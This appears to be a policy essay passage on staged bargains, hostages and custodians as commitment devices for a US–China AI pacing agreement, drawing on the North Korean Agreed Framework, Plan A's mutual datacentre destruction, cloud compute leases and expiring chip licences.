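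Gradual steps work badly when most of the benefit comes only on completion. Lockwood and Thomas give an example in which a party's benefit from the other's cooperation doubles at the moment the other reaches full cooperation. The parties never reach that level, and even very patient ones get an average payoff of only about 0.5, compared with 1.5 under full cooperation.

*Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) describes a related problem when two partners take turns paying for a project. Neither can recover what it has paid, and they may leave a project unfinished even though it would be worth more to them than it cost. The outcome is efficient if the partners make pledges that fall due only once the pledges cover the full cost. The small steps in this model depend on its assumptions. According to *Joint Projects with Commitments to the Final Step* (Samejima, 2020), Compte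 and Jehiel showed that at most two large payments occur when costs are proportional to contributions and the partners value the project differently.

Samejima then considers a partner that can commit only to the final payment. Suppose a project costs 125 and is worth 60 to one partner and 70 to the other, with a weight of 0.9 on the next period. Without any commitment, neither pays anything. If the first partner can commit to paying the last 55, the second pays the other 70 and they complete the project. As in the tranche example, securing the last step makes the earlier ones possible. The partner that commits also gets the whole gain, so negotiators may argue over who gets to commit.

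The last step may need no security if the party taking it gives up almost nothing. Martin and Schlag (2020), in *Split it up to Create Incentives*, assume that people don't break a deal for a trivial gain. Suppose a ferryman carries a passenger across a river and opens the door once the passenger has paid. The passenger has a strong reason to pay because he wants to get out, and the ferryman then has no reason to keep the door shut. If the parties have to split the payments into tranches, the size of each tranche affects how many rounds the exchange takes. In one of Martin and Schlag's examples, it takes 50 rounds with equal tranches and 18 with tranches of the best sizes.

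A safety laboratory could try the ferryman's method by sending its results in encrypted form, collecting the last of the compute, and then sending the key. This works if the laboratory's main burden was running the experiments, because it has already done that work. If its main burden is the advantage it loses when a rival reads the results, it has a reason to withhold the key once it has the compute, so the parties still need the bond.

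### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea agreed on a staged exchange called the Agreed Framework. North Korea had one small working reactor at Yongbyon and was building two larger ones, all graphite-moderated, a design suited to producing plutonium for weapons. It promised to freeze them immediately. In return, a consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan would supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and build two light-water reactors, which are less useful for weapons, by a target date of 2003. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*, North Korea would eventually let international inspectors account for all its nuclear material and then dismantle the graphite-moderated reactors. The full inspections were due when much of the construction of the light-water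 reactors was finished, but before their key nuclear components arrived.

The steps in this deal grew over time, whereas in Pitchford and Snyder's model they should shrink towards the end. The early steps were small and easy to stop, since the consortium could suspend the oil and North Korea could restart its reactor. The largest steps on both sides came late. In 1997 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported an estimate of $4 billion for the new reactors, while the oil cost roughly $100 million a year at its most expensive. North Korea's largest concessions were to give a full account of its past plutonium production and to dismantle its reactors.

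Both the oil and the reactors fell behind schedule. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* found that the consortium had delivered 1.9 million tons of oil by July 1999, but irregularly in the first three years because it was short of money. In *Senate Hearing 105-652*, the chairman of a Senate subcommittee complained that the consortium was $47 million in debt and that North Korea was accusing the United States of failing to honour its core commitments. By June 2002, most estimates put completion of the reactors well beyond 2010 (Congressional Research Service 2002). Because the full inspections depended on progress with the reactors, every delay in construction also postponed verification.

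In October 2002 American officials announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, a separate route to a bomb. The consortium suspended the oil deliveries starting in December. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2003) records that North Korea decided that month to restart Yongbyon. North Korea then expelled the inspectors.

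The United States said North Korea had taken the oil while cheating. North Korea maintained that the United States had broken its promises first and that the American envoy had shown no evidence of enrichment. American government bodies documented the late deliveries that North Korea complained about. But US officials believed the enrichment began in the mid or late 1990s, several years before the reactors were due. If they were right, the missed target date can't have caused it. Enrichment was also inconsistent with a pledge in the framework to carry out an earlier declaration with South Korea, but no step in the sequence tested for enrichment. The framework also had no procedure for deciding who was in breach, unlike the later Iran nuclear deal.

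The encyclopedia entry *Agreed Framework* reports that Joel Wit, who coordinated the framework's implementation at the State Department, said the United States had known about the enrichment since 1998. If so, it kept supplying oil for four years after it detected a breach. Stopping would have risked a restart at Yongbyon, so continuing may well have been the better choice, but North Korea lost nothing for the enrichment in those years. Cutting the bargain into steps still limited the damage. The freeze kept Yongbyon from producing new plutonium for eight years, and the consortium had not handed over a working reactor when the exchange ended.

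### A phased AI treaty

MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence, by Scher and colleagues, includes a staged roll-out from the present situation to the full agreement. The order of the steps should depend partly on whether a state can reverse them. A state can't undo revealing where its datacentres are, because inspectors will still know the locations after it sends them home. Suppose the United States and China each have 100 large datacentres and open ten to inspectors every quarter. If one stops after three quarters, the other has revealed 30 sites and can keep the remaining 70 closed. Small, matched batches would also suit surrendering or destroying chips.

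A halt to large training runs is different, because either state can resume training if the other does, so both states could begin the halt in full on a single day. But a state that trained in secret during the halt would keep the resulting model, so the halt should wait until inspectors cover enough datacentres to make such a run hard to hide. An AI treaty would therefore need its most thorough inspections near the beginning, whereas the Agreed Framework left them until late.

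Opening 100 datacentres at ten a quarter would take two and a half years, and both states could go on training during that time. Scher and colleagues warn that advances in AI would make their agreement less effective, so a roll-out slow enough to build trust could come too late to work. Larger batches would shorten the roll-out, but each state would then reveal more before learning whether the other would do the same.

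Much of the benefit may also depend on nearly every country joining. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China agreement without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. The two powers would get something from each early step, but the lasting benefit comes only with global coverage, as in Lockwood and Thomas's example of a payoff that the parties never reach. States could apply Admati and Perry's remedy by making their obligations conditional on enough others joining. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it. It is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not done so. A shorter list would reduce the number of states able to block the treaty,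 but would also let it take effect with more states outside it.

The draft has no fixed end date, which helps against unravelling. Scher and colleagues intend the restrictions to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and one possible test is whether researchers have had years of success in solving alignment problems. But as that point approached, each state could see that the others would soon be free to train, and might start early to get ahead. If each state had posted a bond that it got back only some time after the restrictions ended, it would have a reason to wait.

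### Steps that nobody can divide

A developer can deliver compute month by month, but the benefit of using it may arrive all at once. Suppose the rival in the twelve-month example finishes a decisive training run in month 8, and the new model is worth an extra 100 to it if it stops sharing results. By stopping then, it gains 110 and loses only 20 from the remaining four months, so the bond has to be 90 instead of 10. Weekly tranches would not help, because one of them would still complete the run. Inspectors can stop a run before it finishes by requiring approval at intermediate points, but the rival can still get the whole gain after the last approval.

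Model weights are similarly hard to divide. A recipient can do little with half the file, but once it has the whole file, the sender has nothing left to withhold. A leak has the same effect, even if no transfer was agreed. Instead of handing over the file, a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access by the month. Access can be divided because the developer can cut it off, but the customer then has to trust the developer to keep supplying it.

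An algorithmic insight may be the hardest case, because a single sentence can reveal it. A laboratory with fifty findings of similar value can release them one at a time, but if one is worth more than the other forty-nine together, the laboratory has a strong reason to withhold it whenever it is due. Scheduling that finding early means the laboratory would lose the most future exchange by withholding it. If that exchange is still worth less than the secret, the parties need a larger bond or a sealed environment for the sale.

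## What can each side pledge as a hostage?

If a bargain includes a large step that can't be split into smaller ones, someone has to pledge something valuable enough to cover it. Whoever holds a cash pledge may be tempted to break the deal and keep the money. David Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, suggests an alternative for a buyer who has ordered rice for delivery in a month. Instead of paying a deposit, the buyer sends his eldest son to live with the seller until the buyer has paid. The buyer badly wants his son back, and the seller gains nothing by keeping him.

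A good hostage is of little use to the holder but so valuable to the giver that losing it would outweigh the gain from cheating. It has to be safe while it is pledged, because a giver that expects to lose it anyway has no reason to keep the agreement. The giver must also believe that the holder would carry out the threat.

### Tyr's hand and William Marshal

Friedman tells two stories in which the hostage failed. One is from the *Prose Edda*, Snorri Sturluson's collection of Norse myths. The gods want to tie up the wolf Fenrir, who has already broken two fetters. They offer him a third as a test of strength and promise to free him if he can't break it. Fenrir doesn't trust them, so he insists on holding the god Tyr's right hand in his mouth. The fetter holds, the gods leave him bound, and he bites off the hand.

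Fenrir had underestimated how badly the gods wanted him bound. The loss also fell on Tyr alone, while all the gods gained from the breach. A government that pledged a private company's datacentres would be in a similar position to the gods, because the officials who decided to cheat would not own the datacentres that were lost.

The other story comes from the twelfth-century English civil war. King Stephen attacked Newbury Castle, which a minor baron named John Marshal held for Stephen's rival, Matilda. John asked for three days and promised to surrender if no relieving army came. He gave his second son, William, as a hostage. Stephen left, and John used the time to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son and could father more. Stephen couldn't bring himself to do it, and William lived to become regent of England.

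Friedman thinks Stephen overestimated how much William was worth to John. Perhaps Stephen did, but a father who loved his son and thought Stephen soft-hearted might have given the same answer. Either way, Stephen had nothing to gain by killing William once John had broken his word. John would have had reason to fear the threat only if Stephen were known for carrying out threats that no longer served a purpose.

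Doubts like John's increase the size of the hostage needed, just as missed breaches do. If the company in the chip deal sees only a one-in-four chance that the laboratory would go through with the forfeiture, the minimum hostage rises from 40 to 160.

### Experiments with volunteers

Raub and Keren (1993), in *Hostages as a commitment device*, combined a game-theoretic model with an empirical test of some scenarios, and Chris Snijders and Vincent Buskens later added experiments. This research covers the Trust Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players can cheat. Raub concluded from these experiments that compensation strongly affects trust. That conclusion conflicts with the requirement that a hostage be useless to its holder.

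Raub outlines an experiment that could show when compensation matters. A random device would decide whether each promisor is able to cheat, and the relying party would know only the odds. The experimenter would vary the chance that the deal goes wrong by accident. Raub's model predicts that compensation will matter more when accidents are likely. He also suggests that people may see a pledge as a kindness and return it by trusting the giver, so even a pledge too small to deter cheating might help.

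In Raub's models, the rules determine what the hostage is worth and when its owner loses it, so neither Fenrir's mistake nor Stephen's can occur. Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof came closer to real conditions in *Fostering cooperation through the enhancement of own vulnerability* (2017). Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma could choose how severely the other player could punish them. They learned to cooperate only when they had this choice, and they cooperated more when they could expose themselves gradually, with each step depending on what the other had done. But these laboratory subjects played for small sums, and none had to worry that a cheat would become too powerful to punish.

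### Cash, shares and chips

Cash would be the easiest hostage for companies to pledge, because its value is known and an escrow agent can hold it. The main cost is that the money sits idle. A developer that could earn 15 per cent a year on $10 billion gives up $1.5 billion for each year of the pledge, even if everybody keeps their promises. The party that wants the assurance can share such costs. Raub points out that employers often pay a new employee's moving expenses and reclaim them if the employee leaves within two or three years. Cash is a weaker hostage for a government, because a large state that believed its security was at stake could accept losing the deposit.

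A company could instead pledge shares in itself. Suppose it is worth 1,000 if it keeps a pacing agreement and 1,500 if it cheats, but must forfeit a fraction s of its shares for cheating. Cheating would then leave the existing owners with (1 − s) × 1,500, which is less than 1,000 if s is more than one-third. In general, if cheating raises the company's value by a proportion g, the pledge has to exceed g/(1 + g) of the company. A gain of 10 per cent requires a pledge of just over 9 per cent, and a gain of 100 per cent requires more than half the company. Unlike a fixed sum of money, this pledge becomes more valuable as the breach becomes more profitable.

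Such a pledge could fail for the same reason as Tyr's hand, because the owners would lose the shares but the executives would decide whether to cheat. Executives could pledge their own shares as well. Any forfeited shares would have to go to someone other than a competitor, since a competitor would be tempted to invent a breach and antitrust authorities would object to it holding the shares. The idea is close to unusable between states, because neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other own a third of a leading AI developer.

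Chips matter to both companies and governments, but they make a poor hostage if the giver hands them over. The giver can't use them, a rival that kept them would gain compute, and they lose value quickly. If chips lose a third of their value each year, a pledge worth 100 is worth about 30 after three years, while the gain from cheating may have grown. The giver gives up much less if it keeps using the chips and the rival only has the power to destroy them. Destroying them also gains the rival no compute.

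### American datacentres in Mongolia, Chinese ones in Canada

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, applies this idea to whole datacentres. Its central proposal, Plan A, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China prevent AI systems from rapidly building their own successors, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

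In an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explained why the plan includes hostages. The world would keep building datacentres during the slowdown, so if the deal broke down, both countries would start racing again with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as they would have had without the deal. He therefore wants the datacentres built after the deal to be destroyed if it collapses, so that the parties return to roughly where they started.

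Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* quantifies the danger. In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of automated AI research about five times faster. At that rate, a burst that would have taken a year in 2030 would run 25 times faster in 2033, taking about two weeks, and about 600 times faster in 2040, taking less than a day.

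Under a plan called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, the United States would put almost all its datacentres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada, next to the United States. The chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival. If either country found that the other had broken the deal, it could stop sending the messages and destroy the other's datacentres. According to 80,000 Hours, the datacentres would be in third countries so that the rival could destroy them without bloodshed, whereas an attack on either homeland could start a world war.

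Forethought adds that chip factories and robots would be in special zones that the rival could also destroy. Each country would keep some chips in storage beyond the rival's reach. These would be divided in the same proportions as before the deal, with 80 per cent for the United States, 8 per cent for China and 12 per cent for the rest of the world.

The threat of destruction would deter cheating in two ways. A state that cheated would lose valuable property, as with any hostage, and also much of the compute it needed to profit from the breach. In the Trust Game, the arrangement raises K, the value of the hostage, and lowers T, the payoff from cheating, whereas a cash bond affects only K.

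### A hostage and an exposed target

Large datacentres are vulnerable even without such a deal. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a theory of deterrence in which a state that tries to dominate AI on its own can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might covertly spoil a training run or, at the extreme, bomb a datacentre. MAIM's proponents believe the AI powers are already in this position because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

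The same building could be a target under MAIM and a hostage under Plan A, but its owner consents only under Plan A. There, the owner agrees in advance to leave the building exposed and accepts that a breach can lead to its destruction. Under MAIM, the owner will try to hide or defend the building and will treat an attack on it as an act of war. MAIM also doesn't require the two sides to agree on what counts as a breach, so a state may cross its rival's limit without knowing where it is.

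A state's willingness to build its datacentres in Mongolia would also be some evidence that it meant to comply, since a state that planned to cheat would have more reason to keep them at home. A rival can't draw that inference from datacentres that were always vulnerable.

Threats of sabotage work badly if nobody can see what a rival is doing. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that seeing this is harder than the MAIM paper acknowledges. An arrangement based on consent can include inspections. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, reports an estimate that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to datacentres that the other side can audit. But the owner of a site pledged as a hostage may withdraw its consent in a crisis. If it denies the breach and orders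 its forces to defend the site, a strike there could start the same war as a strike made without any prior agreement.

### Pre-emption, seizure and false alarms

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman (not the David Friedman who wrote about Tyr) doubts that exposed datacentres would keep the peace. He thinks they could invite pre-emption, seizure, sabotage or destruction in a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, so a government that receives an unclear warning can wait. A datacentre in Mongolia could not survive such a strike, and its owner might feel that it had to use the chips or lose them.

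Suppose the American datacentres are worth 100 to the United States if the deal lasts, nothing if China destroys them, and 60 if the United States immediately uses them for a forbidden training run. The United States then does better to cheat if it puts the chance of an imminent strike above 40 per cent, even if it had always intended to comply. China could make the same calculation and strike sooner if it saw signs of panic in Washington.

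A nuclear first strike can destroy the weapons that the victim would use to retaliate, but attacking an American datacentre in Mongolia would not protect Chinese datacentres in Canada. The attacker would need some other reason to go first. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the plan, suggests that if the American economy depended more heavily on AI chips than China's did, China could gain an advantage by triggering the destruction of both countries' datacentres.

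Seizing the datacentres would also give the attacker the chips. Forethought worries that a state could cheat and then send troops to defend its datacentres, so it suggests barring each country's forces from the area around its own sites. But without American troops nearby, China could more easily capture the datacentres in Mongolia intact. The United States would then want its own way to disable the chips, and China would have to be sure that the same controls couldn't be used to bypass its "continue" messages.

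False alarms are likely because the evidence of a breach may be ambiguous. The critical essay contrasts the radar stations that detect nuclear missiles with a panel of experts who often disagree about whether anyone has launched one. Governments watching for dangerous AI progress would have to rely on something closer to the panel. The scenario includes such a dispute. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. The essay asks whether the plan is meant to produce "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and objects that it specifies no procedure for settling such disputes before they lead to destruction.

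### When the holder doesn't want to strike

Forethought is more concerned that the holder would hesitate, as King Stephen did. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks could, in Plan A, stop China from punishing an American breach, because the United States would then destroy China's datacentres. The losses would include factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy. Future leaders might also care less than the original signatories about the dangers of runaway AI.

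Suppose that China would lose 100 by carrying out its threat to strike, and 400 if it did nothing and an American breach succeeded. It should strike only if it thinks the breach has more than a 25 per cent chance of success. An unclear early reading from a monitoring device might not justify that estimate. By the time the evidence is clear, the United States may have copied its new model to other computers.

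The stored chips give China a further reason not to carry out its threat, because they would return the two countries to the balance of compute that existed before the deal. Forethought calculates that in 2040 China would have about half as much compute as the United States if both kept their datacentres, but only a tenth as much if both lost them. China's threat is therefore less credible than it would be if the two countries stored similar numbers of chips. But storing similar numbers would leave the United States with a much smaller lead after a collapse than it had before the deal, so Washington would have less reason to accept.

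### Replies, and possible changes to the plan

One of the plan's authors replied in the comments on the critical essay that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure for settling disputes. He argued that open research and the threat of destruction would significantly improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. His argument is supported by the fact that datacentres at home are also vulnerable, and an attack on them would probably kill more people. But he didn't explain how a government would tell a breach from a false alarm, or what would stop the country that depended less on chips from triggering the destruction. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the plan was the least bad he knew of, and its authors think it could well collapse.

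A reversible penalty would make false alarms do less damage. Suppose the chance of a false alarm is 3 per cent a year, or about 26 per cent over ten years. If a false alarm leads to the destruction of datacentres worth 100, the expected loss is about 26. If it only stops the "continue" messages for a month, with a loss of 1 each time, the expected loss is 0.3. The rival could then destroy the datacentres only if the owner refused inspection during that month. It would still need the ability to destroy them, because a cheating state might have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism.

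The parties can spend a month investigating a suspected breach only if the breach would take longer than that to succeed. A year-long burst of AI research would leave enough time, but a two-week burst would not. Forethought therefore leans towards limiting the growth of compute and letting software improve slowly instead. Each side would then have more time to investigate and less to lose by carrying out its threat. If this limit proved too restrictive, governments could add datacentres later, but scrapping datacentres that their economies already depended on would be much harder. Forethought acknowledges that software improvements leak more easily to secret projects and may produce systems whose reasoning is harder for people to follow.

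Forethought also suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the datacentres without human approval when they detect a breach. The holder's reluctance could then no longer prevent a strike, but this would also remove the last person who could notice a faulty sensor. An automatic system that merely stopped the chips, by withholding messages, would be less dangerous, since the two governments could restart the chips after discovering a mistake.

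Other countries complicate the plan. Forethought points out that if Europe became a leading AI power, it would have to place some datacentres within American reach and some within Chinese reach. The United States could then stop a European breach only with China's help, and would have no protection if China and Europe cheated together. Mongolia and Canada would have to accept military targets on their territory. Dave Friedman complains that the plan treats them as convenient locations instead of sovereign states. A host government could demand a lot in return, or close the sites after an election.

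Dave Friedman would rather start with narrow obligations, concessions that each side can reverse, outside dispute resolution and withdrawal periods. The experiment by Kopányi-Peuker and colleagues gives some support for starting gradually. The United States and China could each begin by placing 1 per cent of their compute within the other's reach and add more only after a year without an unjustified shutdown. That year would test the monitoring equipment and the hosts' cooperation. It would be weaker evidence of whether either government would refrain from seizing or destroying the datacentres once those sites held most of its rival's compute.

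## Who should have custody of shared chips and datacentres?

Plan A leaves each country running its own datacentres until the other decides to destroy them. A custodian in control of the machines can act earlier and without bombing them, by cutting off a party that breaks the agreement.

Custodians are useful for two kinds of promise. One assures the parties to a pacing agreement that the chips will stop if anyone starts a forbidden training run. The other assures a laboratory with a right to, say, 5,000 chips for six months that they will keep running. Giving the custodian an easy way to stop the chips strengthens the first promise but weakens the second.

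### Why chips suit custody better than weights

A developer can't keep a copy of a chip it deposits, as it can with model weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, calls compute "excludable" for this reason. It adds that large clusters are easy to detect, that inspectors can count their capacity, and that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this supply chain with the nuclear one. Each good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

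Chips may not stay so scarce. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion column by a former congressman who opposes tighter export controls. Belfield also concedes that his proposals would be much less useful if better algorithms let developers train leading models with far fewer chips. A custodian also has to act before a training run ends, because someone can copy the finished weights onto a drive and take them out of the building.

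### Who can start, stop and seize the machines

There are four main candidates for the job.

| Custodian | Who can start the machines | Who can stop them | Who can seize them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in a neutral host state | The operator, on the parties' instructions | The operator, or the host by cutting the power | The host state |
| Jointly run facility | Both parties' staff together | Either party's staff, or the host | The host, or a party that overpowers the other's guards |
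| Cloud provider serving rivals | The provider, at a customer's request | The provider or its government | The provider already owns them; its government could take them |
| Chips with a licence that several parties sign | Enough signers acting together | Any group large enough to block renewal | Whoever holds the building, but the chips soon stop |

A neutral country that hosts a shared datacentre controls the power lines, the police and the courts, and its neutrality can end quickly. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, citing worries that technology and production would leave Europe. China had leverage because European carmakers depended on Nexperia's Chinese factories. It responded by restricting exports from them, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. The owner of a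 datacentre in a neutral country should work out in advance what leverage it would have if the host turned against it.

Like the host, the country that supplies the chips has influence. If the chips are American, the United States can refuse to supply replacements and software updates, so a Chinese user would still depend on it even if the datacentre were in Switzerland.

In a jointly run facility, both parties guard the machines and must agree before any work starts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests such centres for computations too sensitive for either party to run on the other's equipment. But either party could stop the other's work over an unrelated dispute. One remedy would be to put both parties' chips on a single switch, so that neither could stop the other's work without stopping its own. This would restrain both equally only if they had similar amounts of valuable work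 in the facility.

### A landlord that trains its own models

Cloud providers already have custody of large amounts of their competitors' compute. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). SpaceX disclosed in a stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 at one of the two sites it was renting out. Either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

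SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, also wrote that the company reserved the right to take back the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) reported that the press release contained no such clause. Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm. If so, SpaceX, as custodian, would judge whether harm had occurred and benefit from finding that it had, since it could use the chips it reclaimed.

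The deal has since grown. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that Anthropic may pay up to $120.5 billion through 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Neither side can cancel before early 2027, after which the 90-day exit applies again. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reports that Musk had described the original deal as a 180-day lease and claimed that SpaceX had asked for the short term. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* points out that a short lease lets SpaceX take back the chips if it needs them for Grok.

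Suppose that two years before the end of the lease, SpaceX comes to value the chips at $4 billion a month for its own models. It would gain $0.9 billion a month by giving notice, or about $22 billion in total. This wouldn't break a promise, because the contract lets SpaceX leave. Anthropic could deter it only with a termination fee of more than $22 billion or a lease that SpaceX can't end early. Infobae reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly don't let the provider end them early, although all three companies also compete with Anthropic. Unlike most pacing agreements, those contracts can be enforced in court.

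SpaceX has a commercial reason to be a reliable landlord. It now makes more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). If it reclaimed Anthropic's chips to help Grok, Google would have reason to rent elsewhere.

An independent operator has no models of its own to favour, but one of the parties may bribe it. In the running example, the company gains 40 by getting its chips back early, so it could offer the operator up to 40 to release them. An operator that makes a profit of 2 per round from each of ten customers, and gives the next round a weight of 0.9, would lose future profits worth 180 if they all left, so it would refuse the bribe. If the company's deal were its only business, it would lose just 18, and the laboratory should ask it for a bond of more than 22. Under custody,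 the operator therefore needs enough to lose, whether that is business from other customers or a bond.

### Iran's tenth of a French enrichment plant

Weaker parties often hope to secure their supply by owning part of the facility. Iran tried this with Eurodif, a company that France and four other European countries founded in 1973 to enrich uranium at Tricastin in southern France. Sweden withdrew, and in 1975 Iran took an indirect stake of the same size, 10 per cent. It held 40 per cent of a Franco-Iranian company that held 25 per cent of Eurodif. Iran also lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion and expected a tenth of the plant's output.

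After the revolution of 1979, Iran's new government cancelled most of the country's nuclear programme and stopped paying its share of Eurodif's costs. Eurodif claimed compensation and went to the French courts to block repayment of the loan. In 1984 France's highest civil court overturned a ruling that Iran's sovereign immunity protected the money. Iran later asked for enriched uranium, but France refused. Under a final settlement in 1991, France repaid the loan with interest, and Iran remained a shareholder without receiving any fuel. The plant closed in 2012.

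Iran had broken its side of the bargain before France did. Once the dispute began, Iran's shares gave it no way to get uranium out of the plant, because the machines and the money were both in France and the French government controlled exports. Iran had in effect given France $1 billion as security and received no security in return. Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

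A country that paid for a tenth of a datacentre abroad would be in the same position unless it had some control over the machines. It could insist that the operator release its share of computing time automatically each month, or keep control of something the host needs, such as an essential part for making chips.

### A fuel bank with rules for saying yes

The IAEA later designed a fuel bank for countries that worry about being cut off from supplies. The agency's board approved the plan in 2010, and donors pledged about $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. The bank is at a metals plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. By the end of 2019 it held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill the core of one large power reactor.

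Kazakhstan hosts the uranium, but the IAEA owns it, and an agreement between them protects it from confiscation. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA negotiated transit agreements with Russia and China. A member state can buy from the bank if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it can't get fuel on the market or from another government. It must also accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities and have no safeguards dispute before the board. The agency's director general decides whether a country meets these criteria. The country pays the market price in advance, which lets the agency refill the bank.

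Unlike the owners of Eurodif, the bank's custodian has no reactors of its own to supply, and it must apply criteria that its members agreed on before any dispute arose. No country drew on the bank in its first five years, so nobody has tested whether it would deliver under political pressure. The rule on safeguards disputes would exclude a country in Iran's position. A buyer would also need a company to turn the uranium into fuel rods.

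A compute bank could use similar criteria, but it would be expensive to stock. Uranium can be stored for decades, while chips lose value quickly. If a reserve held 10,000 idle chips that cost $30,000 each and lost a third of their value in the first year, it would lose $100 million that year. Working datacentres could provide the reserve more cheaply. Ten operators with 100,000 chips each could promise to free 1 per cent of them, or 10,000 chips in total, within a week for any member that had lost its supply without breaking the rules. If the operators were in several countries, no single government could block the whole reserve.

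The fuel bank's promise is easier to keep because the bank gives up control of the uranium on delivery, whereas a country that borrows computing time depends on the operator every day until the work is finished.

### Licences that run out

Chips could instead have a lock that works wherever they are. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that act as temporary passwords. Each licence lets a chip perform a set amount of work, then the chip shuts down or runs slowly until its operator gets a new licence. Scher and Thiergart add that a licence could also run for a set time, and that a regulator or a counterparty could sign it. They also say that someone could carry it to the datacentre on a physical drive, so the chips wouldn't need an internet connection.

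The length of the licence determines how much a cheat can do after the signers refuse to renew it. If 100,000 chips have just received 30-day licences, they can still deliver

100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million chip-hours.

With one-day licences they can deliver only 2.4 million chip-hours. These are upper limits. If the renewal dates are spread evenly over the month, the 30-day licences still have about 36 million chip-hours left at any moment.

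An Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second when training a model. At that rate, 72 million chip-hours allow a training run of about 10²⁶ operations, which Belfield describes as the usual threshold for extra government scrutiny in 2024. Even 2.4 million chip-hours allow about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. To keep a cluster of this size below that limit, the licences would have to expire within about seven hours.

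If a licence only limits the number of operations, an idle chip keeps its unused allowance. An owner could save up allowances for months and use them on one large run. Each licence should therefore also have an expiry date, so the chip needs a clock its owner can't turn back.

The choice of signers raises the same problem as splitting a key. If the United States, China and a neutral body must all sign, any of them can stop the chips by refusing. Suppose each can sign on 99 per cent of days and their failures are independent. With one-day licences that need all three signatures, the chips would stop on about 11 days a year even if everyone meant to renew. If two signatures were enough, the chips would stop on about one day every nine years, but any two signers could renew a licence over the third's objection.

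A sharing agreement needs the opposite arrangement. On the first day, the signers could give the laboratory a six-month licence that lets its 5,000 chips run only the laboratory's work. The company that owns the building could still cut the power, but it couldn't use the chips for its own training, so it would no longer gain the 40 from withholding them.

Licences also make seizure less attractive. A host state that seized a datacentre running on one-day licences could use the chips for at most a day, unless it could break the lock.

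### What engineers had built by late 2026

Nobody has publicly shown a lock that would withstand a determined state. Scher and Thiergart think engineers might add licences to today's chips by changing their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls them. They think this is very unlikely to be secure against a government, though cameras and seals could help by revealing attempts to tamper with the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers locks in the hardware more robust but slower to develop, and expects manufacturers to include them only if a regulation or treaty requires it.

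The experts whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted disagreed about whether any hardware mechanism could work between rival states. The most optimistic believed engineers could reach production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic believed it was impossible. Even after a design is ready, old chips without locks will remain in use. If the world's stock of AI compute doubles each year and every new chip has a lock, a quarter of the total will still be unlocked after two years.

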